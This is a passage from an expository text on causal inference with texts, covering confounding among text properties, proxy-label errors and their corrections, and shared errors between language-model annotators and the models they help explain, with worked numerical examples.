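The first line splits the average by the other properties. The second replaces observed responses with potential ones. This requires random assignment, so that the people who saw each kind of advertisement are a fair sample of everybody, and it requires $Z$ and $B$ to capture everything in the text that affects the response. The third line changes the weights, which is valid if either $Z$ and $B$ are independent, so that the mix of other properties is the same among attacks as in the whole set, or $B$ is irrelevant, so that $E[Y(1,b)]$ is the same for every $b$. The same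 steps work for $Z=0$, and subtracting that result from the one for $Z=1$ gives the average treatment effect.

If both halves of the last assumption fail, the derivation stops at the second line. The difference in means then compares attacks, with the properties that usually accompany attacks, to other advertisements with theirs. (Errors in the two averages could still cancel by coincidence, a possibility that Fong and Grimmer acknowledge and set aside.)

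They illustrate this with invented turnout rates. Let $B=1$ if an advertisement focuses on policy.

| Turnout | No policy focus ($B=0$) | Policy focus ($B=1$) |
|---|---|---|
| Not negative ($Z=0$) | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Negative ($Z=1$) | 0.35 | 0.39 |

A negative advertisement lowers turnout by 0.05 if it ignores policy and by 0.11 if it focuses on policy. The article's running text swaps these two labels, but its tables support this reading.

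| Case | Policy focus among negative ads | Policy focus among the others | True effect | Difference in means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent properties | 60% | 60% | −0.086 | −0.086 |
| Policy has no effect on turnout | 25% | 67% | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Confounded | 25% | 67% | −0.08 | −0.107 |

In the independent case, the true effect is $0.4\times(-0.05)+0.6\times(-0.11)=-0.086$, which equals the difference in means. In the second case, turnout is 0.40 without an attack and 0.35 with one, regardless of the advertisement's policy content, so the rarity of attacks and policy appearing together does not bias the difference in means.

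In the confounded case, half of all the advertisements focus on policy, so the true effect is $0.5\times(-0.05)+0.5\times(-0.11)=-0.08$. Average turnout is $0.75\times0.35+0.25\times0.39=0.36$ after negative advertisements and $\tfrac13\times0.40+\tfrac23\times0.50=0.467$ after the others. The difference, −0.107, is a third larger in magnitude than the true effect, because a focus on policy raises turnout and negative advertisements are less often about policy than the others. Recruiting more voters would make the estimate more precise but would not remove this bias.

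As in the earlier star-rating example, replacing the readers with a model does not remove the error. If the model gives each kind of advertisement exactly the score in the table, the difference in means is still −0.107.

### Aliasing in published experiments

Fong and Grimmer say that another property of a text aliases the treatment when the two change together. To see how often this could happen, they reviewed 51 articles that used texts as treatments, published in two leading political science journals between 2015 and 2019. All but one tried to estimate the effect of a property rather than of an exact message.

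| Type of experiment | Articles | Another property may alias the treatment | One text per condition | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 29 | 66% | 97% | 62% |
| Field | 13 | 54% | 77% | 46% |
| Conjoint | 5 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Laboratory | 4 | 75% | 100% | 75% |

They judged that another property "may" alias the treatment, which doesn't show that the published results are wrong. The zero for conjoint experiments makes sense. In these experiments, respondents judge a candidate or policy described by a list of attributes, and the researcher normally draws each attribute separately at random, so the listed attributes are independent by design.

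One example is an experiment by Valenzuela and Michelson on whether appeals to ethnic or community identity make people vote. The treatment text made such an appeal, but it also urged people to vote and reminded them of the month of the election. The control text did none of this and instead concerned the environment, asking people to recycle. If turnout differs between the groups, the cause may be the appeal or the reminder.

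Measuring the reminder would not help, because everyone who read the appeal also read the reminder. With one text per condition, both independence and overlap fail. The researcher could redefine the treatment as "an appeal together with a reminder", but theories of ethnic identity make no predictions about that combination.

The usual advice is to write two texts that are identical except for the treatment. This removes large differences like those in the recycling text, but small ones are hard to avoid. Adding "she served in the Navy" to a candidate's biography also makes it longer, and replacing another sentence to keep the length constant removes the information in that sentence.

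Readers can also infer things that the text never mentions. Someone who learns that a candidate served in the Navy may assume that the candidate is conservative. Other political scientists had already studied this problem. Fong and Grimmer treat it as separate from aliasing because it arises after the text has reached the reader, while aliasing would remain even if readers inferred nothing.

### Properties that result from the treatment

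Fong and Grimmer advise against adjusting for every other property of a text, because some may be consequences of the treatment. For example, if the ominous tone of an attack is a consequence of the attack, adjusting for tone removes part of the effect.

Adjustment can also create bias where there was none. Suppose half of all advertisements attack an opponent and half, independently, concern a grim subject such as crime. An attack lowers turnout by 2 points and a grim subject lowers it by 6. The tone is ominous if either is present, but tone itself has no effect on turnout. The unadjusted difference in mean turnout between advertisements with and without an attack is −2 points, which is correct.

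If we compare only the advertisements with an ominous tone, attacks seem to raise turnout by one point. Half of the ominous attacks have a grim subject, so the attacks in this group lower turnout by $2+0.5\times6=5$ points on average. The ominous advertisements without an attack lower it by 6 points, because they all have a grim subject, since nothing else could have made them ominous.

In most research, timing helps to separate causes from consequences, as when a person's schooling comes before their first job. Timing doesn't help with a finished text, because all its properties reach the reader together. Whether an advertisement's tone is a consequence of the attack it contains depends on how people write advertisements.

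Researchers explaining a model must also decide which other properties of the text to hold fixed. Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) built the *LIBERTy* datasets of artificial texts from causal graphs that they specified. In their graph for job applications, gender affects an applicant's rated quality only through factors such as education and work experience. When they change an applicant's gender, they let the factors it affects change too, so the new personal statement may also describe a different career. A researcher who held the career fixed would instead measure only how the model reacts to gender itself, which may well be the better measure for an audit of discrimination.

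### Correlations in the evaluation texts and in the training data

When the reader is a trained model, a correlation between two properties in the evaluation texts, on which the researcher runs the model, biases the estimate of either property's effect. If the properties are also correlated in the training data, that correlation shapes the model itself and so changes the true effect, which a good explanation should reveal.

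Suppose critics give two more stars when the food is good, and nothing else affects their ratings. One model is trained on reviews in which praise of the food and praise of the service are unrelated, and it adds two stars for food and nothing for service. Another is trained on reviews in which the two nearly always occur together. Their effects are hard to separate in these reviews, and the model adds 1.5 stars for food and 0.5 for service. A researcher estimates the effect of praising the service from the raw difference in average scores, on two sets of evaluation texts. In the correlated set, 80 per cent of the reviews that praise the service also praise the food, compared with 20 per cent of the other reviews.

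| Raw difference for service | Balanced evaluation texts | Correlated evaluation texts |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained on balanced reviews | 0 | 1.2 |
| Model trained on correlated reviews | 0.5 | 1.4 |

The balanced texts give the true effects, 0 and 0.5. On the correlated texts, the two models look almost the same, although one of them ignores the service. Changing the evaluation texts or adjusting for the food corrects this. Retraining the model on balanced reviews would also remove the 0.5, but the explanation would then be of a different model.

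The two correlations usually occur together, because researchers split one collection at random into training and evaluation texts. A raw difference of 1.4 stars then shows only that at least one of the correlations is present.

What counts as a nuisance also depends on the purpose. Some researchers use language models as stand-ins for human subjects. In *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, Gui and Toubia (2023) found that changing the treatment in a prompt systematically changes other details that the prompt leaves unspecified. For example, a higher price might also imply that the simulated shopper lives in a richer town. They compared such simulations with a real experiment on 40 products and found that these changes can lead to implausible demand estimates. Telling the model how the experiment was designed improved the results for every model they tested.

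*The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) traces the problem to the training data. If richer people tend to see higher prices in that data, the model simulates a richer shopper when the price is higher. Income, a confounder in the data, then lies on a path from treatment to outcome in the simulation. This biases predictions about human shoppers, but it is part of the effect when the goal is to explain the model, because the model does respond to the price this way.

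### Experiments with planted correlations

Goyal and colleagues tested the distinction in 2019 by building correlations into sets of images for which they could compute the true effect. In the simplest set, each image contains one red or green bar, which the classifier labels as horizontal or vertical. The concept being tested is the bar's colour, and changing it and rerunning the classifier gives its exact effect. In another set, they pasted the same object into pictures of bathrooms and showers, two scenes that classifiers easily confuse.

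They also built an estimator for cases in which nobody can repaint the image. It uses a conditional variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress each image into a short code and rebuild it from the code, the class and the concept. One version draws a random code, generates two images from it, one with the concept and one without, and compares the classifier's scores. The other infers the code of a real image and generates a copy with the concept switched.

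| Images | Share with the concept in each class | True effect | Two generated images | Real image and altered copy | Raw difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bars | 60% and 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| Bars | 99% and 50% | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.69 |
| Bars | 98% and 2% | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.97 |
| Bars | 99% and 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Scenes | 60% and 40% | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
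| Scenes | 99% and 50% | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.49 |
| Scenes | 95% and 5% | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.79 |
| Scenes | 99% and 1% | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.84 |

For the bars, the raw difference almost entirely reflects how colour and orientation are paired in the images. If 60 per cent of horizontal bars and 40 per cent of vertical bars are red, and the classes are equally large, a classifier that is always right labels 60 per cent of red bars and 40 per cent of green bars as horizontal. The difference is then 0.20 even if the classifier makes no use of colour, which is close to the reported 0.21.

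A classifier need not learn a correlation that is present in its training data. Even when 90 per cent of the horizontal bars and 10 per cent of the vertical ones were red, the classifier learned to ignore colour, and the true effect of colour stayed at zero. TCAV, a popular method that looks for a concept's direction in the model's internal activity, still gave colour its maximum score of 1.0. (A TCAV score is the share of images for which a small step in that direction raises the class score, so it does not measure how large the effect is.) In the scenes, a mix of 60 and 40 per cent was enough for an effect of 0.13. Goyal and colleagues had chosen two easily confused scenes because classifiers ignored the object when the scenes were easy to tell apart.

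Comparing two generated images gave estimates within about 0.06 of the true effect throughout. Altering real images worked much less well and sometimes recovered only half the true effect or less. In both versions, the generator learns from the same biased images as the classifier, so it may add a car when asked for a bicycle. This weakness matters more outside the laboratory. Goyal and colleagues therefore suggest checking that the estimated effect is large when the concept is the class itself and near zero for a dummy concept added at random. Their generator passed both checks on coloured digits, though they warn that passing does not prove an estimate correct.

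*CausaLM* applied the design to text. In one experiment, a BERT classifier identified the mood in short template sentences, and the concept was whether a person's name was typical of African Americans or of Europeans. Swapping the name changed the predicted probabilities by 0.014 in total when names and moods were unrelated in the data, and by 0.345 when their correlation was 0.24. In film and product reviews, deleting all adjectives changed the predictions by 0.397 with the original data and by 0.634 when the correlation between adjectives and positive ratings was raised to 0.76. Raising it only to 0.4 did not increase the change (0.376).

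The raw differences were mostly too low here, at 0.19 for names and 0.126 for adjectives under the strongest correlations. Confounding is one possible reason. Another is that the true effect averages the absolute change for each text, while the raw difference compares two averages, so increases for some texts cancel decreases for others.

More recent work confirms that one can't tell from the training data alone which patterns a model uses. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, studied models that decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They had a language model propose superficial patterns, kept ten that were associated with particular labels in the training data, and edited each pattern out of real examples without changing the right answer. BERT responded to nine of the ten patterns, and RoBERTa, a similar model with more thorough pretraining,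 responded to six, although both had learned the task from the same data. Neither relied on the combination of "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, even though it multiplied the odds of its label by ten.

On film reviews, the same procedure found that the classifier used none of the patterns tested (0 of 5 in one collection and 0 of 8 in another). These patterns were mostly sentiment words, and the edits had to preserve the sentiment, so other expressions of praise or blame presumably replaced them. The result therefore shows that the classifier doesn't depend on those particular words, but not that it ignores sentiment words in general. Ravuru and Srivastava also concede that an edit cannot keep every other property fixed, and that they often removed several patterns at once, so each pattern's estimated effect is an upper limit.

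A model's response to a property can also differ from the property's effect in the world that produced the data. Toker and colleagues could compare the two because they had written the rules behind their texts. In interviews about violence at work, changing a nurse's age shifted the true outcome probabilities by 1.154 in total. It shifted the predictions of three models trained on such interviews by between 0.512 and 1.045, and those of GPT-4o, which had no such training, by 0.300. Toker and colleagues suspect that developers deliberately made models like GPT-4o less sensitive to demographic details. But changing race in these interviews shifted GPT-4o's predictions by 0.724, more than the true shift of 0.484. An explanation of GPT-4o should report 0.300 and 0.724, even though they differ from the true effects.

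### Every confounder is in the text

Fong and Grimmer point out that when texts reach readers at random, or when the reader is a model, every possible confounder is in the text. A researcher who thinks of a new confounder can go back and measure it, as Fong and Grimmer did with mentions of dates in an experiment on Hong Kong and with positive sentiment in a study of Donald Trump's tweets. With other observational data this may be impossible, because information that a study didn't record, such as people's occupations in a study of smoking, may be lost.

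They recommend starting with properties that are common and likely to affect the response. When effects add up, the bias from omitting a property is its effect multiplied by the difference in how often it occurs with and without the treatment. If irony appears in 2 per cent of attacks and 1 per cent of other advertisements, and lowers turnout by 10 points, leaving it out biases the estimated effect of attacks by only a tenth of a point.

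Nobody has a full list of the properties that could act as confounders. For human readers, researchers can at least ask what they themselves would notice. A model may respond to punctuation or to a turn of phrase that no person would think of as a property, and the comparison of BERT with RoBERTa suggests that each model needs its own list. Automatic searches find only some of these properties. The search that Ravuru and Srivastava use finds patterns that a short program can test for, so it misses shortcuts based on topic or style.

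A researcher studying a model can find out that a list of properties is incomplete by running the model on two reviews that agree on every listed property. If the scores differ, the model is responding to something the list leaves out. The test doesn't identify the missing property or show whether it tends to accompany the treatment, and it can bias the estimate only if it does.

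## Errors in measuring the property

The comparisons so far assume that the researcher knows which texts have the property. In practice, someone has to label thousands of texts, usually with a word list, a trained classifier, a language model or paid annotators. These labels, called proxy labels, are wrong for some of the texts. For example, a list of polite words misses "I know this isn't your fault" and marks "thanks for nothing" as polite.

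Labelling errors are a separate problem from a vague definition. *What is a protest anyway?* (2025) describes an imaginary student who gives a language model a large set of news articles and the instruction "Classify as protest: yes/no". If the student has not decided whether a strike or a vigil counts as a protest, some articles have no correct label, and statistical correction cannot provide one. The methods below therefore require a settled definition of the property.

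### Correction with known error rates

Take 1,000 complaints about credit cards. Half are polite, and companies answer 350 of those 500 in time (70 per cent). They answer 250 of the 500 rude ones in time (50 per cent), so politeness has an effect of 20 points. A classifier misses 20 per cent of the polite complaints and marks 10 per cent of the rude ones as polite, which produces these counts:

| | Marked polite | Marked rude |
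|---|---|---|
| Answered in time | 305 | 295 |
| Answered late | 145 | 255 |
| Share in time | 67.8% | 53.6% |

A researcher who trusts the labels gets an effect of about 14 points.

Wood-Doughty, Shpitser and Dredze (2018), in *Challenges of Using Text Classifiers for Causal Inference*, show how to recover the true counts. In each row of the table, let $N_1$ and $N_0$ be the true numbers of polite and rude complaints, and $q_1$ and $q_0$ the numbers that the classifier marks polite and rude. Let $m$ be the miss rate and $a$ the false-positive rate. Then

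$$q_1=(1-m)N_1+aN_0,\qquad q_0=mN_1+(1-a)N_0,$$

and solving for $N_1$ gives

$$N_1=\frac{(1-a)q_1-a\,q_0}{1-a-m}.$$

For the complaints answered in time, this is $(0.9\times305-0.1\times295)/0.7=350$. For the late ones, it is $(0.9\times145-0.1\times255)/0.7=150$. The true rate for polite complaints is $350/500$, or 70 per cent, and the effect is 20 points again. The method is called matrix correction because the researcher inverts the matrix formed by the two equations.

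Wood-Doughty and colleagues let the error rates differ for every combination of confounder and outcome. With one yes-or-no confounder and a yes-or-no outcome, the researcher has to estimate eight rates from texts with known true labels. Their 2018 article defines each rate as the chance that the truth differs from a given label. But the formula requires the chance that the label differs from a given truth, which is how Pryzant and colleagues define the rates when they derive the formula. Using the 2018 article's definition, the formula would give 239 polite complaints answered in time instead of 350.

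The correction can be unstable in practice. Wood-Doughty and colleagues tried it on synthetic data and on Yelp reviews, where a classifier inferred from the words whether the reviewer had given a high rating. The corrected estimates varied enormously. On the synthetic data, using the classifier's labels uncorrected worked better, probably because the classifier there was almost perfect.

Dividing by $1-a-m$ magnifies mistakes in the error rates when the classifier is poor, because $1-a-m$ is then small. Suppose the researcher puts the false-positive rate five points too high, but only for complaints answered in time. This mistake reduces the corrected effect from 20 points to 17 with the classifier above, and to 7 with one that gets 40 per cent of each group wrong. Wood-Doughty and colleagues suggest that researchers who don't know the error rates exactly could use the method to find a range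 for the effect instead.

### When errors shrink the effect but keep its sign

Pryzant and colleagues ask what a researcher can conclude without knowing the error rates. Let $T$ be the property as readers perceive it, $\hat T$ the proxy label, and $B$ everything else in the text that readers respond to. Two error rates matter at each value of $B$, and both start from the label:

$$e_0=P(T=0\mid\hat T=1,B),\qquad e_1=P(T=1\mid\hat T=0,B).$$

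So $e_0$ is the share of marked texts that lack the property, and $e_1$ is the share of unmarked texts that have it. Write $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ for the average response to texts with and without the property at that value of $B$. The marked texts are a mixture of the two kinds, and so are the unmarked ones:

$$\begin{aligned}E[Y\mid\hat T=1,B]&=(1-e_0)\mu_1+e_0\mu_0,\\E[Y\mid\hat T=0,B]&=e_1\mu_1+(1-e_1)\mu_0.\end{aligned}$$

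Subtracting the second line from the first leaves $(1-e_0-e_1)(\mu_1-\mu_0)$. Averaged over $B$, this is their Theorem 2:

$$\psi^{\text{proxy}}=E_B\big[(1-e_0-e_1)(\mu_1-\mu_0)\big].$$

The printed proof has a sign error in the middle lines but ends with the right formula. If the true effect is 0.20, and 10 per cent of the marked texts lack the property while 15 per cent of the unmarked texts have it, the estimate is $0.20\times(1-0.10-0.15)=0.15$. The estimate is too small but has the right sign, and the researcher can be sure of that without knowing the error rates.

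This holds only if the labels are better than chance, meaning that $e_0+e_1<1$, or equivalently that marked texts have the property more often than unmarked ones. If both error rates were 0.6, an effect of 0.20 would appear as −0.04.

The effect must also have the same sign in all kinds of text. Suppose politeness raises the chance of a timely reply by 30 percentage points for credit cards and lowers it by 10 for mortgages, and that there are equally many complaints about each. The average effect is +10 points. If the labels are perfect for mortgages but so poor for credit cards that the measured effect there is only a fifth of the true one, the estimate is $0.5\times6-0.5\times10=-2$ points.

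The theorem does not list the remaining condition. Its proof, in the paper's Appendix E, relies on a lemma in Appendix D, which assumes that the label is unrelated to the outcome once the true property and the text are known. In other words, the polite complaints that the classifier misses must get the same response, on average, as those it catches.

This can fail because politeness comes in degrees. Suppose half of all complaints are polite, half of those effusively and half faintly. Effusive politeness raises the chance of a timely reply by 30 points and faint politeness by 10, so the average effect is 20. A word list marks exactly the effusive complaints. Marked complaints gain 30 points from politeness, and unmarked ones gain 3.3 on average because a third of them are faintly polite. The estimate is therefore 26.7 points, above the true 20, whereas the theorem predicts 13.3.

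The estimate must also adjust for $B$. Pryzant and colleagues prove that otherwise it can be wrong by any amount, even if the label is highly accurate.

### Relabelling what a word list misses

Since errors shrink the effect, better labels should bring the estimate closer to the truth. Pryzant and colleagues observe that the texts a word list marks usually do have the property, but that the list misses many others that have it too. Their method, T-boost, trains a simple classifier to predict the word list's labels from all the words in the text. It then marks every unmarked text to which the classifier gives a probability above one half. For example, reviews that contain "excellent" may often also contain "couldn't stop listening", so the classifier can learn to recognise praise that uses no word on the list.

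T-boost never removes a mark. When Pryzant and colleagues instead let the classifier relabel all the texts, it removed many correct marks, and the estimated effect dropped from 14.60 points to 10.00. The word list alone gave 11.21, and the true effect was 15.54.

Their full method, TextCause, combines T-boost with a language model that adjusts for the rest of the text. They tested it on 17,000 Amazon reviews of music, with simulated clicks as the outcome. The treatment was a five-star review rather than a one- or two-star review, the confounder was whether the product was a CD, and the proxy labels came from a list of positive words. The table gives the average distance from the true effect over eight versions of the simulation, in which the true effect ranged from 8 to 19 points.

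| Method | Mean distance from the truth, in points |
|---|---|
| Word list, no adjustment | 3.58 |
| Word list, adjusted for the product | 4.43 |
| T-boost, adjusted for the product | 2.51 |
| Word list, adjusted for the text | 2.39 |
| TextCause | 0.37 |
| Matrix correction with known error rates | 0.13 |

Adjusting for the product made the word list's estimates worse. In this simulation, confounding raised the estimates and label errors lowered them, so the two partly cancelled until the adjustment removed the confounding. Matrix correction did best, but it used the true error rates, which a researcher rarely knows.

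Pryzant and colleagues write that the methods that adjusted for the text always underestimated the effect, as the theorem predicts. But in their figures, TextCause slightly overestimated it in all four versions with strong confounding, by at most 0.25 points, which may be sampling error.

Pryzant and colleagues also built a case in which confounding reverses the sign. The true effect was −14.99 points, and the word list with adjustment for the product gave +6.29. TextCause gave 0.50, with a standard error of 1.3. They count this as a success, because the theorem places the estimate between zero and the truth. But the same labelling method had shrunk the effect very little in the main simulation, so label errors can hardly explain the loss of a 15-point effect. Most of the loss probably comes from confounding that the adjustment failed to remove. A researcher who saw only the 0.50 would conclude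 that good reviews make no difference to clicks, when in this case they greatly reduce them.

TextCause also depends on fairly accurate labels. When the labels were less than 90 per cent accurate, the word list or T-boost without text adjustment could give a more accurate estimate than TextCause, and below 80 per cent every method quickly became unreliable. The theorem shows why. If half the texts have the property and the labels are 80 per cent accurate, with errors spread evenly ($e_0 = e_1 = 0.2$), the estimate keeps only 60 per cent of the effect.

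### Why accuracy is a poor guide

When a property is rare, even very accurate labels can shrink the estimated effect as much. In *Who Is the Regression About?*, Farahat (2026) had a language model label 35,618 LinkedIn job postings as remote or not, to estimate the pay gap between the two. Remote work is a fact about the job rather than a feature of the wording, but the labelling problem is the same. In the tenth of the postings where remote work was rarest, employers listed only 60 of the 3,562 jobs as remote. The model labelled 26 postings as remote, 16 of them correctly.

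Those labels are 98.5 per cent accurate, but a program that marked no postings would have been 98.3 per cent accurate. Among the marked postings, 38 per cent are not remote, and 1.2 per cent of the unmarked ones are remote. Together, these errors shrink the measured pay gap by 40 per cent, even if they have nothing to do with pay.

Accuracy can also mislead when the analysis uses the classifier for another purpose. Wood-Doughty, Shpitser and Dredze (2021), in *Generating Synthetic Text Data to Evaluate Causal Inference Methods*, created artificial texts in which the wording revealed a hidden confounder, such as a patient's social class in a doctor's notes. The true effect was 0.1, but ignoring the confounder gave an estimate of −0.1. They compared matching and propensity weighting, which use the classifier to predict the treatment from the text, with matrix correction, which uses it to predict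 the confounder.

On the most realistic texts, which a small language model had written, a more accurate classifier did not reduce the error of matching or weighting (the correlations between accuracy and error were 0.11 and 0.01). A propensity score should reflect how the confounders influence treatment, and a classifier can get better at predicting treatment without capturing that influence any better. Greater accuracy did reduce the error of matrix correction (the correlation was about −0.57). Matrix correction is the closer parallel to labelling a property, although its classifier measured a confounder and not the treatment.

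In the same experiments, when at least 200 records were labelled with the confounder's true value, discarding the text and analysing only those records did as well, on average, as matrix correction on the full set.

### Errors related to the outcome

Farahat extends the shrinkage formula to cases in which the labels' errors are related to the outcome. Among texts with the same value of whatever the researcher adjusts for, the difference between marked and unmarked texts is

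$$\hat\tau=(1-e_0-e_1)\,\tau+\kappa_1\Delta_1+\kappa_0\Delta_0.$$

Here $\tau$ is the true difference. $\Delta_1$ is the average outcome of the texts with the property that the label catches, minus the average for those it misses. $\Delta_0$ is the average outcome of the falsely marked texts minus that of the texts the label rightly leaves unmarked. The weights are

$$\kappa_1=(1-e_0)m+e_1(1-m),\qquad\kappa_0=e_0(1-a)+(1-e_1)a.$$

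If the errors are unrelated to the outcome, both $\Delta$s are zero and only the shrinkage remains. In the example of effusive and faint politeness, $\kappa_1$ is two thirds and $\Delta_1$ is 20 points. Together they add 13.3 points to the theorem's 13.3, which gives the 26.7 found above.

When $e_0$ and $e_1$ are small, $\kappa_1$ is close to the miss rate $m$. So misses can distort the estimate a lot even if they are a tiny share of the unmarked texts.

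In the LinkedIn data, the model missed 55 per cent of the remote jobs. It caught postings that announced remote work near the top and missed those that mentioned it once in a long description. Long postings tend to be for better-paid jobs, and the remote jobs it missed paid about 8 per cent more than comparable ones it caught. Where remote work was rarest, the true pay gap was 0.417 on a logarithmic scale. Shrinkage reduced it to 0.251. The selective misses lowered it by another 0.139 and the false positives raised it by 0.029, giving the 0.141 estimated from the labels.

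Across all the postings, the labels gave a remote pay gap of 0.086, or about 9 per cent, while Farahat's corrected figure is 0.14, or about 15 per cent. To find out why the figures differ, Farahat changed the labels in several ways, using the employers' own entries as the standard.

| Labels | Estimated pay gap (log scale) |
|---|---|
| Employers' entries | 0.150 |
| Language model | 0.086 |
| Language model, false positives removed | 0.077 |
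| Language model, misses removed | 0.153 |
| Language model, same number of misses but chosen at random | 0.128 |

About two thirds of the bias thus comes from which jobs the model missed, and one third from how many it missed. Researchers usually check a model by reading a sample of the texts it marked. Here they would have found nothing wrong, because about 95 per cent of the marked postings were remote according to their text.

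These results come from one dataset and one fairly small model (7 billion parameters). Farahat shows that false positives can matter more when a property is rare and the misses are random. To find out which case applies, someone has to read unmarked texts as well as marked ones.

### Corrections for labels made by language models

Language models have made labelling so cheap that researchers now label whole collections instead of samples. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) warns that the choice of model and prompt can introduce errors into results based on these labels. Labelling more texts narrows the confidence interval but does not reduce the bias. In Farahat's data, none of 200 resampled 95 per cent intervals contained the true value.

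Most recent corrections combine the cheap labels with a small random sample that people label carefully. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, call their version design-based supervised learning. It was made for labels that serve as the outcome of an analysis. For each text $i$ they replace the label with

$$\tilde Y_i=\hat g_i+\frac{R_i}{\pi_i}\,(Y_i-\hat g_i),$$

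where $\hat g_i$ is a prediction based on the cheap label, $Y_i$ is the expert's label, and $R_i$ is 1 if the text is in the expert sample and 0 otherwise. The probability $\pi_i$ of being in the sample is known exactly, because the researcher chose it.

For example, suppose the prediction for a text is 0.7, the expert would say 1, and the text has a one in ten chance of being selected for expert labeling. Nine times out of ten its value is 0.7, and otherwise it is $0.7+0.3/0.1=3.7$. A value of 3.7 makes no sense for a single text, but the average is $0.9\times0.7+0.1\times3.7=1$, which is the expert's label. The average matches the expert's label however bad the prediction is, though a bad prediction makes the estimate less precise. Egami, Hinck and colleagues warn that without such a correction, even quite accurate labels can lead to biased estimates and invalid confidence intervals.

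Prediction-powered inference, another method from 2023, uses the same idea. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) points out that the validity of both methods depends on how the researcher draws the expert sample, not on assumptions about the model's errors.

A treatment label takes a little more work to correct, because it determines which texts the researcher compares. Farahat corrects the averages that go into the comparison. Of the 1,000 complaints in the example, the classifier marks 45 per cent as polite, and 30.5 per cent are both marked polite and answered in time. Suppose people read a random sample and find that the true figures are 5 and 4.5 percentage points higher. The corrected figures are then 50 and 35 per cent, so companies answer $35/50$, or 70 per cent, of the polite complaints in time. Since they answer 60 per cent of all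 complaints in time, they answer $(60-35)/50$, or 50 per cent, of the rude ones.

The effect is 20 points, as with matrix correction, but the researcher did not have to estimate error rates or divide by $1-a-m$. The method also remains valid if the errors are related to the outcome. It requires a sample large enough to measure the differences well, and people must be able to judge the property correctly from the text.

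Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Large Language Models*, also conclude that researchers who measure a concept with a language model need to combine its labels with other evidence. Their correction, too, applies whether the labels are the outcome or an explanatory variable in a regression. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) lists software for several of these methods.

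When no expert labels exist, a statistical model of the errors may be the only option. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* estimates the error rates from repeated judgements of the same texts, using a method that under some conditions needs no expert labels. According to the paper, the results without expert labels are more sensitive to wrong assumptions about how the errors arise.

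The expert sample can also be wrong. Farahat checked postings that the language model had apparently marked as remote by mistake and found that 86 per cent were remote according to their text, so the employer's entry was the error. Seeing the outcome can also influence readers. A person's judgements of remote status followed pay about three times as steeply when the salaries were visible as when they were hidden, though Farahat calls this difference suggestive rather than conclusive. Farahat therefore recommends hiding the outcome, having two readers follow a written rule, and drawing the sample from both marked and unmarked texts.

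### Errors that the annotator shares with the explained model

All these results still apply when the reader is a trained model. We can compute the model's score exactly for any number of texts, so sampling error nearly vanishes and labelling errors make up a larger share of the remaining error. A new danger is that the annotator is now often a language model too. In *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs* (2026), a language model proposes the concepts and labels the texts with them, and the method then relates the concepts to the explained model's predictions. In *Walk the Talk?* (2025), an auxiliary language model determines which concepts the explained model's own explanations name as influential.

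A property can seem to have an effect when it has none if the classifier and the model that annotates the property both react to the same irrelevant cue. Suppose that a classifier ignores praise of the food but raises a review's score from 0.4 to 0.8 if the review is full of exclamation marks. Half of the reviews praise the food and, independently, half are full of exclamation marks. The annotating model labels a review as praising the food if it either does so or is full of exclamation marks.

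| Review (a quarter of the texts each) | Annotator's label | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Praise and exclamation marks | Praise | 0.8 |
| Praise only | Praise | 0.4 |
| Exclamation marks only | Praise | 0.8 |
| Neither | No praise | 0.4 |

Reviews marked as praising the food score 0.67 on average and unmarked ones 0.40, so the praise seems to raise the score by 0.27. The true effect is zero, and labeling errors that only shrink effects would have left the estimate at zero.

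Adjusting for the exclamation marks does not solve the problem. Every review that has them is labeled "praise", so overlap fails because there are no unlabeled reviews to compare them with. Among the reviews without exclamation marks, the comparison correctly gives zero, but that covers only half the texts. If the annotator sometimes ignored the exclamation marks, some reviews that had them would lack the label, and adjustment would give zero for all the texts. Even then, the researcher would first have to discover that the annotator was relying on exclamation marks.

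Language models do share many errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had nine models judge how pairs of sentences relate to each other. All nine were wrong on 5.1 per cent of about a thousand items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such item. The average correlation between two models' errors was $\rho=0.391$, so the number of independent judges that the panel was worth is

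$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}=\frac{9}{1+8\times0.391}\approx2.2.$$

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) is closer to the problem of explaining language models, because it studies one model judging another's answers. The judge marked wrong answers as right when it would have made the same mistake, so it overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company or family.

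Choosing an annotator from another company, as that result suggests, may not help. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that judges from different companies were about as correlated as judges from the same one, and that more accurate judges do not necessarily make more independent errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found shared errors even between language models and a different kind of automatic judge. These studies examined answers and ratings, and did not measure how often an annotator shares a cue with the model it helps to explain.

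High agreement between two annotators is therefore weak evidence that their labels are right. In *RAW*, Kireyev (2026) studied whether people stop using a chatbot after it refuses a request. A language model labelled the refusals, and a second model agreed with it on 89 per cent of the responses. Kireyev also reports how the disagreements affect each estimate. Comparing the two models' labels can reveal errors that only one model makes, but not errors that both make.

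A random sample with human labels can detect shared errors, even if nobody has thought of the cue that causes them. In the restaurant example, the annotator marks 75 per cent of the reviews as praising the food, while people find such praise in 50 per cent. With the corrected averages, reviews with and without praise both score 0.6, so the effect is zero. If the "expert" labels came from another language model that made the same errors because of exclamation marks, the correction would leave the estimate at 0.27. Farahat used a language model for a first reading of the LinkedIn sample but personally made or reconciled every decision.

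## Properties discovered from the same data

In the examples so far, someone named the property before trying to measure it, but often nobody knows which property to name. A bank may have 100,000 complaints and a record of which ones it answered late, but no theory about what in the wording led to late replies. It could let an algorithm search the complaints for properties associated with late replies, and then estimate their effects.

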